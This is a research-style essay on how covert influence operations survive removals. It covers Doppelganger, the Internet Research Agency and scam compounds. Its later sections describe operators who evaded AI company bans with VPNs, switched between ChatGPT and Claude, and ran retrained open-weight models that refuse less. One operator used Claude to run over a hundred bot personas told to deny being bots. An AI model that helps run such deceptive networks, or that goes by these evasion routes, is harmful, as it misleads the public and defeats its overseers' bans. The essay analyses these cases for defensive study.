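### The 2026 halt and the smaller campaigns

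Doppelganger stopped its activity on Meta's services in late January 2026 for more than a month. It returned in March with adverts accusing Hungary's Tisza party of making shadowy deals with Brussels. Meta says it detected the activity before the Hungarian election and removed the assets. In late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

The election probably explains the timing better than Meta's enforcement does. Meta had been blocking the operators every day for years without stopping them, and they came back with the same methods.

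The contractors were also running smaller campaigns. Meta removed three that it describes in detail.

| Contractor | Main targets | Assets removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | EU and Ukraine | 21 | about 1,300 | not given |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 51 | about 9,600 | about 10,400 |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm | Moldova, United States, Ukraine, several African countries | 144 | about 8,000 | about 900 |

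The two ANO Dialog campaigns put more work into their accounts than Doppelganger did into its disposable Pages. The Armenian campaign promoted the Strong Armenia party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan before the parliamentary election of June 2026. It ran its own media brand and was also active on TikTok and YouTube. One of its invented personas was "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The operators also made AI-generated videos in which such characters matched their profile pictures.

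The campaign aimed at Moldova and the United States combined propaganda with opinion polls. Its operators asked leading questions and then advertised the answers as reliable statistics. In the United States, they placed favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev on news sites that publish material for money, promoted the articles with adverts and asked Americans whether they viewed him positively. The operators may have run the American poll to find out whether the campaign was changing opinions, or to get another figure to show a client.

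SDA's campaign brought back links, forwarding addresses and country restrictions, all of which Doppelganger had stopped using on Meta's services by the end of 2024. The operators were willing to try these methods again with new accounts and website names.

Meta attributes the shift from one large operation to several smaller ones to years of defensive pressure, but the client's priorities may matter as much. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes later SDA files that include proposals for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries. Separate campaigns were also not entirely new. In August 2024 Meta reported a network of 128 Facebook accounts and Pages aimed at Ukraine and Moldova, and traced it to people with connections to earlier SDA campaigns, among others.

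The three campaigns had 216 assets in total, while Doppelganger lost at least 5,000 accounts and Pages in one summer. Their invented characters, like Spamouflage's personality accounts, are harder to replace than a Page made for a single advert. Takedowns may therefore damage the new campaigns more than they damaged Doppelganger, if Meta can find these smaller, less repetitive networks.

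## Networks that moved elsewhere, shrank or shut down

Doppelganger's contractors kept coming back to Meta's services for years. Other operators have concentrated on services that removed less, carried on with far fewer accounts, or stopped. These outcomes are harder to document than regrowth, because a platform can search for returning networks only on its own service, and because an operation that has closed looks much like one that has become better hidden.

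### Ninety accounts that Meta named on X

On 30 November 2023 Meta reported networks from China, Russia and Iran and listed 90 X accounts connected to them. Of these, 85 were connected to the Chinese networks, three to the Iranian one and two to the Russian one. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* tracked what happened to those accounts.

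Eleven weeks later, X had removed four of them. A Washington Post article pointed this out on 16 February 2024, and X suspended another 81 about 12 days later. Five were still active on 25 April: all three Iranian accounts, one Russian and one Chinese.

The delay probably did little harm. The Chinese accounts had 5,739 followers in total, or about 67 each, and hardly anyone reacted to their posts. Most posed as North Americans, and twelve posted the same complaint about tariffs in almost identical words.

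X's sweep also missed part of the network. The researchers found 21 more accounts that resembled the Chinese ones, with profile pictures apparently taken from real people's LinkedIn pages. Eleven disappeared around the time of the sweep, but ten stayed up. At least one of the ten was not a replacement for a removed account, since its operators had created it in May 2023, around the same time as many of the accounts on Meta's list.

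The two Russian accounts belonged to brands that were active mainly on other platforms. "Military Wave" had 54 followers on X and 31,230 subscribers on Telegram. X removed the account of the other brand, "People Say", but its operators continued on TikTok and Telegram under that name and as "People's Press". They had about 13,200 followers on TikTok and 5,400 on Telegram. The TikTok account seems to have replaced an earlier one that Meta had named. Its pinned video of a safari had 7.9 million views, while most of its posts had a few hundred.

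Stanford FSI says these accounts moved to Telegram and TikTok, but the dates make it uncertain whether Meta's takedown was the cause. The operators of People Say announced their new Telegram channel on 12 October 2023, seven weeks before Meta published its report. They blamed organised complaints to Telegram and said that several European countries had blocked their old channel. Meta may have removed their Facebook accounts before it announced the takedown, but the operators described the new channel as a replacement for the old Telegram channel rather than for Facebook.

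An earlier check found that platforms differed widely in how they responded to Meta's leads. In August 2023 Meta named hundreds of domains and accounts on 16 other services, most of them connected to Spamouflage. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, found a week later that 11 of the 16 services had removed nothing. X had removed 10% of the accounts named there, Medium 40%, TikTok 62% and Reddit 95%. TikTok's figure was lower until The Guardian wrote about the accounts.

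These companies may have examined Meta's evidence and disagreed with it, or limited the accounts' reach in ways outsiders could not see. Most of the accounts also had almost no audience, which made them a low priority. But if other services leave an operation's accounts alone for weeks, its operators can keep working there without rebuilding anything.

### The Moldova network and its Telegram channels

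Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* describes a network of 51 assets that the company removed in the third quarter of 2024. The network's operators worked mainly from Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and ran about a dozen invented Russian-language news brands. They criticised President Maia Sandu and promoted pro-Russian parties. They also offered people money, food and concert tickets for following the brands or painting the brands' names as graffiti.

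The operators used their fake Facebook accounts partly to send readers to Telegram, where Meta listed ten channels, a chat group and a bot. They also had three TikTok accounts and a group on the Russian social network OK. They lost about 335,000 followers on Instagram, but the vast majority were outside Moldova, so the operators had probably bought them. Meta linked the network to the people behind a service that sells fake likes and followers on seven platforms, so this part of the audience would have been easy to replace.

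Meta did not report what the operators did next. To show displacement, a researcher would need evidence that they posted more on Telegram after the takedown or gained readers there. If the Telegram channels carried on as before, the takedown removed one way for readers to reach them but did not displace the operation. Many claims of displacement have the same problem, because operators now often set up on several services from the start.

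A Page from the Russian network that Meta removed in the previous quarter, which targeted Ukraine and Moldova, had promoted one of this network's Telegram channels. Meta also found weaker links to a network from Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, that it had removed in December 2020. Some of the same people may have been involved in both and changed countries and targets between the two takedowns, but the links are too limited to establish that.

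### The Internet Research Agency after 2018

Between 2014 and 2017, the Internet Research Agency ran thousands of accounts to reach a mass audience. Facebook kept finding networks linked to people from the agency, but most of those it found in 2019 and 2020 were much smaller. Graphika's *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* covers 50 Instagram accounts about American politics. DFRLab's *Disinformation campaign removed by Facebook linked to Russia’s Internet Research Agency* (2020) describes nine assets that promoted United World International, an anti-Western website. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke* (2020) describes an exception, a network aimed at African countries.

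| Facebook's announcement | Assets | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 50 | Americans |
| 1 September 2020 (PeaceData) | 15 | Left-wing readers in the US and UK, and Arabic speakers |
| 24 September 2020 (United World International) | 9 | English and Turkish speakers |
| December 2020 | 370 | Several African countries |

PeaceData was a website that posed as an independent news outlet. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues called it the smallest operation linked to the Internet Research Agency exposed until then. Its invented editors used AI-generated faces on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, a first for known accounts linked to the agency. They hired real freelancers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Between February and August 2020, the site published over 500 articles in English and over 200 in Arabic.

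The Facebook accounts and Pages had just over 14,000 followers, almost all on the Arabic Page. In 2016, one of the agency's accounts, "Black Matters U.S.", had about 20 times as many. The English Page had received 198 likes by late August. The Arabic Page had received 14,000, but over 9,600 of them came on one post in one day, which suggests that someone bought them.

Facebook acted on a tip from the FBI, less than four months after the operators set up the two Pages. Twitter suspended five accounts, and both companies blocked links to the site. The website stayed online at first, according to Packet Storm's *Facebook takes down network of fake accounts*, and its operators denied the accusations and appealed. They could still publish there but had lost their usual means of bringing in readers.

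The operators had also changed how they produced their material. In October 2019 they mostly copied posts from real users, but in March 2020 they employed activists in Ghana to write for them. Nimmo and colleagues point out that this helped the operators avoid the language mistakes that had exposed earlier accounts. It also created witnesses who could later describe how the operation worked.

The fall from thousands of accounts to 15 overstates the decline. A carefully built fake editor may take as much work as dozens of crude accounts, and the African network shows that people linked to the agency could still run hundreds of assets at the end of 2020. They may have shifted effort from the United States to places where Facebook and the FBI were watching less closely, or they may equally have been following the business interests of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the agency. The decline was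 clearest in operations aimed at Americans.

Between the 2016 election and September 2020, Facebook disrupted about a dozen operations tied to the agency or its associates, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook removes Russian disinformation network*. The activity continued after 2020. In 2022 Meta connected people from the agency's past operations to Cyber Front Z, a Russian group that used fake accounts to post about the war in Ukraine, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*.

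### Older operations and newer contractors

Meta reported in August 2024 that older Russian operators, including those linked to the Internet Research Agency, tended to change their methods significantly after a takedown. After repeated takedowns, a number of them moved elsewhere on the internet or shut down. Meta said that the contractors Russian clients had hired since 2022 instead kept creating new accounts and made little effort to build an audience on social media. It expected these contractors to continue for as long as their customers wanted, whether or not the work had any effect.

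The agency's record supports the claim about changing methods. It is weaker evidence that takedowns led to closure, because people linked to the agency were still active after at least five years of takedowns.

The Russian operation Secondary Infektion became less active after Facebook removed some of its accounts in 2019 and researchers began to publish its methods, but it probably did not shut down. Graphika traced it from 2014 to early 2020 across more than 300 websites and platforms, where it planted forged documents and false stories. Its operators lost little when a platform removed accounts they had used only once. Nobody has publicly identified them, which makes it hard to tell whether they stopped or changed their methods, but in 2022 the security company Mandiant linked new false stories about Ukraine to the operation.

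The contractors' persistence is easier to see. One network in the same Meta report began with a Page for an invented group called the Ukrainian European Front. Facebook's automated systems disabled the Page the day it appeared. The operators tried again a few days later and lost that Page too. They then attempted a third, on which they blamed "Putin's trolls" for the closure of the second. The operators of two other Russian networks in the report kept publishing on their websites after Meta removed their accounts. Meta found one of these networks, which it linked to a Moscow marketing firm, while looking for attempts to revive an earlier, cruder operation.

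But the two generations overlap. The people behind the Ukrainian European Front were connected to earlier campaigns by the Internet Research Agency, the Social Design Agency and News Front. News Front returned to Facebook with barely altered methods in 2021, before the contractors Meta had in mind appeared. Those contractors have also changed their methods under pressure, as Doppelganger's operators did when they dropped links from their adverts. The Internet Research Agency was a private company with a wealthy backer, so paid outsiders were in use before 2022.

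How operators responded to removals probably depended more on what they were trying to build than on when they started. Operators with real followers to lose have reason to change tactics or move to platforms where accounts last longer, while those who use each account for one advert can just make another. Meta's contrast therefore describes two ways of working that happened to be more common at different times.

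### Takedowns, indictments, sanctions and the loss of a patron

The Internet Research Agency faced all the usual pressures from governments and platforms, so the order of events gives some indication of which ones mattered. Platforms began exposing its accounts in 2017. In February 2018 US prosecutors charged the agency, Prigozhin and 12 other people with interfering in American politics, and the US Treasury sanctioned the agency a month later. In June 2023 Prigozhin led a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. The agency closed that year, and he died in a plane crash in August.

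The charges and sanctions did not stop the work, since all the networks in the table above came later. People in Russia were unlikely to face an American court, and the agency's money came from inside Russia. The charges may still have made it harder to recruit or travel, and platforms and the public learned from the criminal investigation how the agency worked. No published evidence separates these effects from those of the takedowns.

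Takedowns are the most likely reason later operations reached so few Americans. Facebook removed PeaceData's Pages while the operators were still looking for an audience, whereas the agency's early accounts had years to find one. The operators also took expensive precautions, such as hiring outside writers, that would have made little sense if nobody had been looking for them. However, American readers had heard a lot about Russian trolls by 2020, and some of the new material may have failed because it was dull.

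The loss of its patron seems to be the best explanation for the agency's closure. The agency had survived about six years of removals and more than five of sanctions, then shut down in the year its backer broke with the Kremlin. This is only one case, and takedowns may already have made the agency less valuable to its owner. Some of the people involved continued this work after the closure, as the 2024 and 2026 networks linked to them show. Other organisations could hire them because there was still demand for such work.

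As with the Social Design Agency, exposure may have benefited the operators. Meta says Prigozhin turned the Internet Research Agency's failures to evade takedowns into press coverage that made it look powerful.

### What real communities do

Takedowns affect real followers differently from fake accounts because each real follower decides separately whether to move with the network. Two cases involving communities of real people give some idea of how many do.

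Kiwi Farms is a web forum whose members have long harassed people, including many transgender people. In August 2022 a Canadian activist they had targeted began campaigning for internet companies to drop the site. Cloudflare, which protected it from floods of malicious traffic, ended its service on 3 September, and several other companies followed. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, used a complete copy of its public posts to see what its members did.

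Users first moved to the forum's Telegram channels, where posting rose sharply. On some days in October and November, the two services together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. When the forum returned, its users quickly went back. Vu and colleagues found no significant increase in activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm. The members apparently wanted the forum's particular community and used Telegram while waiting for it to return.

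Yet many users did not return. By the end of 2022, daily posts, active users and visits were all about half their previous level. The study defines core members as the 9% of users who had written about 80% of the posts. About 49% of them posted again after Cloudflare's decision, compared with 13% of other users. The fall in daily activity is better evidence of the decision's effect than these percentages, which overstate it because they cover everyone who had posted since 2013, including some who must have left years earlier.

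The core members who stayed were almost as active as before, writing about three posts a day instead of 3.5. The publicity also drew in new people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and 1,488 apparent newcomers had posted by the end of the year. For the first two weeks, their posts scored two to two and a half times more toxic than usual on an automated measure.

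The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the forum's owner kept switching suppliers, built new defences and eventually hosted the site through a company the owner had founded. The owner also had all the forum's old posts. Someone who loses a Facebook Page cannot restore it from a backup this way, because Meta controls the service it ran on.

The second case is closer to an influence operation. On 27 July 2021 Twitter suspended eight accounts that promoted reviews of the 2020 presidential vote in Arizona and other states. One anonymous person had created seven of them, and Twitter said the accounts had broken its rules on platform manipulation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Twitter Suspends Several Accounts Promoting MAGA Audits, Including AZ Audit’s Official Page*. But many of the people who shared the accounts' posts were real supporters.

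In *Network Ripple Effects*, Simeone and Corman (2025) compared tweets about the review from the month before the suspensions with those from the month after. They mapped which accounts retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to one another. They also removed the eight suspended accounts from the earlier map to see how much of any change came from the absence of those accounts alone.

*Network ripple effects* reports that the later map had 46% fewer accounts and 55% fewer connections, far more than the deletion alone removed. The right-leaning cluster shrank from 6,380 accounts to 1,395, while the left-leaning one fell only from 2,623 to 2,223. Only ten accounts retweeted in close enough coordination to look automated, so most of the accounts that fell silent probably belonged to real people. Calls to join in and publicise the review mostly ended.

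The left-leaning accounts provide a rough comparison, because a general loss of interest in the review should have shrunk both sides by similar amounts. But supporters may have lost interest for their own reasons or continued elsewhere. A week before the suspensions, the person behind the seven accounts had advertised Telegram channels for the state campaigns. After the suspensions, "Gab", the name of a rival network, became a characteristic word in the tweets. The study did not count how many people moved.

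A second analysis of the same suspensions seems to conflict with the first. Rohlinger, Rose and colleagues (*Does the Musk Twitter Takeover Matter?*, 2023) examined 245,020 tweets from the ten days before and nine days after, focusing on 148 widely retweeted accounts and the ten most frequent posters each day. They found no evidence that the quality of information improved or that the people leading the conversation changed much.

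Both findings can be correct because Simeone and Corman measured how many people took part, while Rohlinger and colleagues looked at the most prominent accounts, which had their own followers and did not need the suspended accounts. The takedown seems to have discouraged ordinary participants without changing the minds of the most committed.

The sharing of links to false information also fell after Twitter's much larger removals following the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A study of more than 550,000 users found that it dropped by about half, according to Northeastern University. The shock of the attack and the end of the election season may have caused some of that drop.

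A covert operation usually combines both kinds of participant. Its operators are paid to return and have much in common with the owner of Kiwi Farms. Its real followers are mostly casual readers who came across a post and may never look for the replacement. This would explain why rebuilt networks such as Spamouflage's regained accounts much faster than they regained readers. It also suggests that an operation with a genuine audience has more to lose from a takedown than one made up only of fake accounts, unless that audience cares enough to follow it.

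### The action against scam compounds in May 2026

Most takedowns affect one service or supplier, but an action against online fraud in May 2026 affected several at once. It targeted scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mainly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to defraud people online. The US Department of Justice, the FBI, the Royal Thai Police and several companies took part, and Meta describes what each one did.

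| Participant | Action |
|---|---|
| Meta | Removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups |
| Microsoft | Suspended about 20,000 accounts |
| Coinbase | Froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency |
| SpaceX | Cut off thousands of Starlink satellite internet kits |
| Royal Thai Police | Arrested 63 people and identified new compounds |

It makes sense to remove a group's accounts and cut its internet connection on the same day, because the group then has fewer ways to recover. A group that loses only its accounts can normally buy more with its remaining money, and one that loses only its internet connection can still use its accounts from another building. The police could also detain people, which no platform can do.

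Nobody has published a measurement of regrowth after this action. All the figures describe what the participants removed, froze or seized. They do not show how many of the 1.4 million assets the groups replaced, how long this took, or whether victims lost less money in the following months. The 63 arrests are few for an industry of this size; Sri Lankan authorities arrested more than a thousand foreigners connected with cybercrime in the same year. Meta did not say how many of the 63 were managers.

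Those arrests are one sign that the industry is spreading. Police also raided scam centres in an operation involving the United Arab Emirates, and investigators have reported that the industry has expanded into other countries. Meta attributes the shift to pressure on the compounds in Southeast Asia. The industry could also be growing, with new groups copying a profitable business while the old ones carry on. Only evidence that the same people or money had moved would settle which explanation is right.

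The same caution applies to Meta's broader statement that disruption mostly displaces threats. Besides the compounds and Doppelganger's smaller campaigns, Meta mentions spyware firms that reappeared under new names after sanctions or lawsuits, and terrorist groups that rebuilt on other services. These examples are real, but a company that investigates threats will notice those that come back and may never hear of those that quit. Nobody, including Meta, can say what share of removed networks moved.

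### What makes a removal last

Removals seem to last longest when operators lose something that money cannot quickly replace. A real following is the clearest example, though the loss depends on how attached the followers are. Targeting a website is less effective. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified 40 coordinated accounts on X promoting sites such as patriotvoice.site before the US election. Links to three of these sites fell sharply after mid-July 2024, probably because the sites had gone offline.

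This apparent success, which involved no account removals, is uncertain because the researchers counted only links to particular sites and their data end in July. The count would also have fallen if the operators had switched to new addresses, as Doppelganger's did after the US seizures. Meta argues that operations built around websites will persist unless someone disrupts their websites and hosting together, but a determined client can pay for new hosting too.

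Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off one supplier after another is unlikely to work if the authorities cannot arrest, restrain or deter the people who maintain a site. Even police action may not be enough while demand continues. After the FBI seized RaidForums, a market for stolen data, several successors appeared. FBI raids on services that sell attacks on websites significantly reduced the number of attacks, but the market for them recovered quickly.

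It also matters how long those opposing a network persist. The companies and activists who acted against Kiwi Farms stopped after a few months, but the forum's owner kept going. Meta's daily blocking of Doppelganger has never made the operators leave, but it has kept them from using their most effective methods for long periods. When an operation has a determined client, a platform may be able to keep the audience small only while it keeps removing the accounts.

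## AI-assisted operations after bans and removals

An AI company that bans an influence operation can cut off access only to its own models. Several operations have continued after a ban by using other companies' tools, models on their own computers, or methods that never involved AI. The bans have been more useful as a source of information, because operators type things into a chatbot that they would never post online.

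### What a model ban removes

After an AI company bans an influence operation's accounts, the operators can no longer use them to write posts, translate articles, make images or produce code. They keep what they have already generated, along with their social media accounts, followers, websites, staff and budget. Their posts stay online until a platform removes them.

Banned operators may have little trouble opening new accounts. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so the Chinese and Russian operators it banned in June, August and October 2026 had already used VPNs to hide their location. They could try the same method again.

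A model can also refuse a single request while the account stays open. The Chinese operators banned in June asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". It refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but it wrote their comments about American electricity prices. Most requests from influence operators look harmless on their own, such as translating a text or correcting code. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in how a group of users behaves, which takes longer than judging one prompt.

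How much a ban hurts an operation depends on what the operators needed the model for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most-viewed tweet, with over 150,000 views, came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed, with 57, came from an account with 827.

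Six tweets are a small sample, but the same model wrote all of them at the same time, so the difference probably came from the accounts. A ban would have stopped the supply of tweets, which a human writer or another model could replace, but it would not have affected the account with 600,000 followers.

### Stop News

OpenAI first exposed Stop News in October 2024. The operation came from Russia, apparently from a marketing company, and ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. A year later OpenAI reported banning more accounts working for the same operation. The people using these accounts also wrote adverts for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites, so they probably did covert political work for clients alongside ordinary advertising.

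It is unclear whether the first ban interrupted the operation. By January 2025, about three months after OpenAI's first report, the operators had a TikTok channel on which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia, so any interruption to that part of their work was short.

However, they had shifted from generating an unusually large number of images in 2024 to generating mostly text in 2025. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also found that their use of AI images had fallen sharply since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The drop was probably due more to publicity than to lost access, because operators who could open new ChatGPT accounts could also have used them to make images. They may have decided that the images made them too easy to recognise.

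The operators had also begun making short videos with several tools. They pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for a video model from each one. OpenAI could not tell which company's video model they used.

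Using separate tools for scripts and videos makes a ban by one company less effective. If the operators lose ChatGPT, they can still make videos from scripts written elsewhere, and they keep their scripts if they lose the video model. They also did not check the results closely. One French caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that someone transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and no French speaker read it.

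The new videos reached a modest audience. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each, and the 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. The operation's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

OpenAI lowered the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale from 3 to 2 to correct its assessment of what the operation had achieved before the ban. The original rating relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. The lower rating therefore does not show that the ban reduced the operation's reach.

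### A2Z and Nine—emdash Line

In 2024 OpenAI also banned the accounts behind an operation it called A2Z. The following year, Anthropic banned a user who ran an influence-for-hire business and had used its Claude model to direct over a hundred social media bot accounts. OpenAI later said the same actor was behind both operations.

The operator gave Claude more responsibility than Stop News gave ChatGPT. According to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The operator kept a record of each persona's characteristics and past activity, and instructed the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots. The network served at least four campaigns.

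OpenAI's ban did not end the operator's business. OpenAI presents the case as a striking example of an actor moving between models, but nobody has published when the operator started using Claude. The ban may have pushed the operator to Claude, or the operator may already have been using both companies' models and lost access to one.

The second ban may have done more damage. An operator who uses a model to time every comment has to rebuild part of the system when access ends, while one who uses it for captions can write them by hand. Anthropic's report also gave OpenAI the information it needed to connect the two cases, so changing companies did not hide the operator for long.

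Nine—emdash Line shows more directly that an AI company's ban does not remove an operation's social media accounts. The operation, which probably came from China, used ChatGPT to generate posts that attacked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and Hong Kong's democracy activists, and that claimed Vietnam was damaging the environment in the South China Sea. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, a group of the operation's X accounts continued to post. The Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered that group independently. X had suspended many of the operation's other accounts by October 2025.

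These accounts had almost no audience, and often their only replies came from other accounts in the operation. OpenAI did not report whether the accounts posted less after the ban or where their new text came from. The operators may have been using up stored comments, writing by hand or using another model. One of their most damaging items, a video that appeared to show Marcos taking drugs, never depended on ChatGPT. The Philippine government had called the video a fake.

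### The refused campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister of Japan. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and posts that stirred up anger over living costs and American tariffs. The model refused, according to OpenAI's February 2026 account.

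At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead with five of the six planned themes, leaving out favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes about Takaichi. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv user had marked four of their five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators had probably used another image generator.

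The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and possibly not at all, since the operators could have been preparing accounts while the user was asking for advice.

Platforms did more to disrupt the campaign. By the user's count, they removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had hardly any audience. In late November, none of the videos on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. But OpenAI could examine only what the platforms had left online, so it may have missed posts that did better before they disappeared.

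The operators continued after these losses. In November, accounts began using a new version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, and the YouTube channel reposted one of its earlier videos with the new wording.

The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations" and described work similar to Spamouflage's, including a website that OpenAI had already linked to that operation. According to the user's reports, there were 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. One unit had published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify the figures, but people reporting to their superiors have little reason to understate their success, so the low engagement figure is fairly believable.

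Some of the work used the platforms' own enforcement against critics of the government. The user described provoking Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filing thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. In another case, a Chinese official described giving a platform forged documents from an American county court to try to get content removed. A platform that removes accounts faster in response to complaints may therefore also silence more of an operation's targets.

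### Why open-weight models limit bans

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, each request goes to the company's computers, so the company can refuse it, examine it later or close the account. An operator who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where the developer does not see the prompts and cannot withdraw the copy. The operator can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

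According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. The reports also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, but they are consistent with the Takaichi campaign, which went ahead without OpenAI's models.

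Running a model locally requires suitable hardware and people who can maintain it. A provincial police force can afford these more easily than a small marketing company can. Model quality may not matter much to an operation that mainly needs one- or two-sentence comments, especially if their reach depends mostly on the account that posts them, as with the Rybar tweets.

Not everyone who could use a local model does so. The police-linked user still went to ChatGPT to plan a campaign and polish reports. The two groups of Chinese operators banned in June 2026 used American AI to criticise American technology policy, and OpenAI said it did not know why. They may have preferred its English or found it more convenient, or individual workers may have chosen their own tools.

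These cases cannot show how many operators have switched to running AI models themselves, because OpenAI sees only those who still use its models. If OpenAI catches fewer operations, fewer operators may be using AI, or more may be running it themselves.

### The Meliorator seizures

Operators can also write their own software for managing accounts. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X connected to Meliorator, a Russian program for creating and running invented personas. The department said an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the program's development. The operators used email addresses on the two domains to register accounts, and X suspended the accounts.

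The operators lost their personas and a means of making more on the same day, which is more than a model ban can achieve. But they were in Russia and could keep copies of the program. It is unclear whether they bought new domains and started again. If they did, outsiders would have struggled to connect the new accounts to the old ones, because the shared email domains had been one of the clearest links between them.

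### Meta's cases in 2026

Meta said in its second threat report of 2026 that it had found some use of generative AI in every network in the report, from single profile pictures to largely automated production of text, images and video. That left no recent networks without AI for comparison, so Meta's cases cannot show whether AI helps an operation survive a takedown.

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a detailed account of one return. An Iranian network of 304 assets, nearly all on Instagram, grew out of an operation begun on X in 2024. Some of its accounts belonged to carefully developed characters, such as an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, each with several AI-generated photographs. A larger group of simpler accounts liked, shared and commented on the characters' posts. About 41,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but Meta found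 negligible engagement from genuine communities.

After Meta removed the network, the operators quickly tried to return with much simpler accounts that had little personal detail and published few original posts. Some accounts commented on protests and the government's crackdown inside Iran. Others posed as Americans but did almost nothing, and Meta thinks the operators were keeping them in reserve. Meta's automated systems removed some of the new accounts, and its investigators removed the rest.

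AI had made convincing portraits easy to produce, yet the operators did not rebuild the characters. Perhaps the images were only a small part of the work, because somebody still had to invent and maintain a history for each character. Or the operators may have expected to lose the accounts quickly and decided detailed characters were not worth the effort. The protests in Iran are a third possible reason, since they gave the operators an urgent domestic task that needed many comments at short notice.

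Meta attributed another network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. Its operators posed as people from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist conflict, and promoted the central government. They used AI to choose targets, write in English and Urdu, develop a website, and create realistic "journalists" who conducted video interviews. The investigation began with information from another company. Meta removed 45 assets, including Pages with about 64,000 followers, but did not report whether the operators came back.

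The Israeli influence-for-hire network came closest to automation. Meta found that the network's operators had connected their software directly to an AI company's model, which wrote comments to suit each post. Large groups of fake accounts published these comments under the network's main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". The network criticised candidates in France's municipal elections and used a small group of bots to target New York's mayoral campaign.

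An AI company could stop such a system immediately by closing the account that supplies the comments. But programmers can usually connect this kind of software to another model without rebuilding all of it, and the "child" accounts would still exist. Meta did not say whether the AI company acted.

Meta concluded that it could still find AI-assisted networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections. For example, a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write original articles for its websites, but one group of its accounts then posted identical messages within a very short time. But Meta based its conclusion on the networks it caught, which provide little evidence about any that used AI to avoid such mistakes.

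Removals by platforms and bans by AI companies can also reinforce each other. Meta removed a Russian network of 66 assets that targeted Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, and shared its findings with OpenAI. OpenAI investigated independently and banned the network. The operators lost their Facebook accounts and their access to ChatGPT, but most of the articles they had promoted were genuine and remained available on other sites.

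### OpenAI's cases in 2026

In the four operations below, ChatGPT did different kinds of work, and most of it supported something the operators had built by other means.

| Operation | Main work done with ChatGPT | What the ban could not remove |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon (June) | Comments, images, work reports and code | Social media accounts and plans for replacing them |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Posts promoting the institute | The institute's website and Telegram channels |
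| Dark Clark (October) | Internal reports | A research centre with local staff |
| Bogus Bylines (October) | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | Articles that real outlets had published |

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon treated losing accounts as a normal risk and planned for it. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, and they posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report analysed how Facebook operates and recommended convincing everyday personas, backup accounts, and enough separation between accounts to hide that they were connected.

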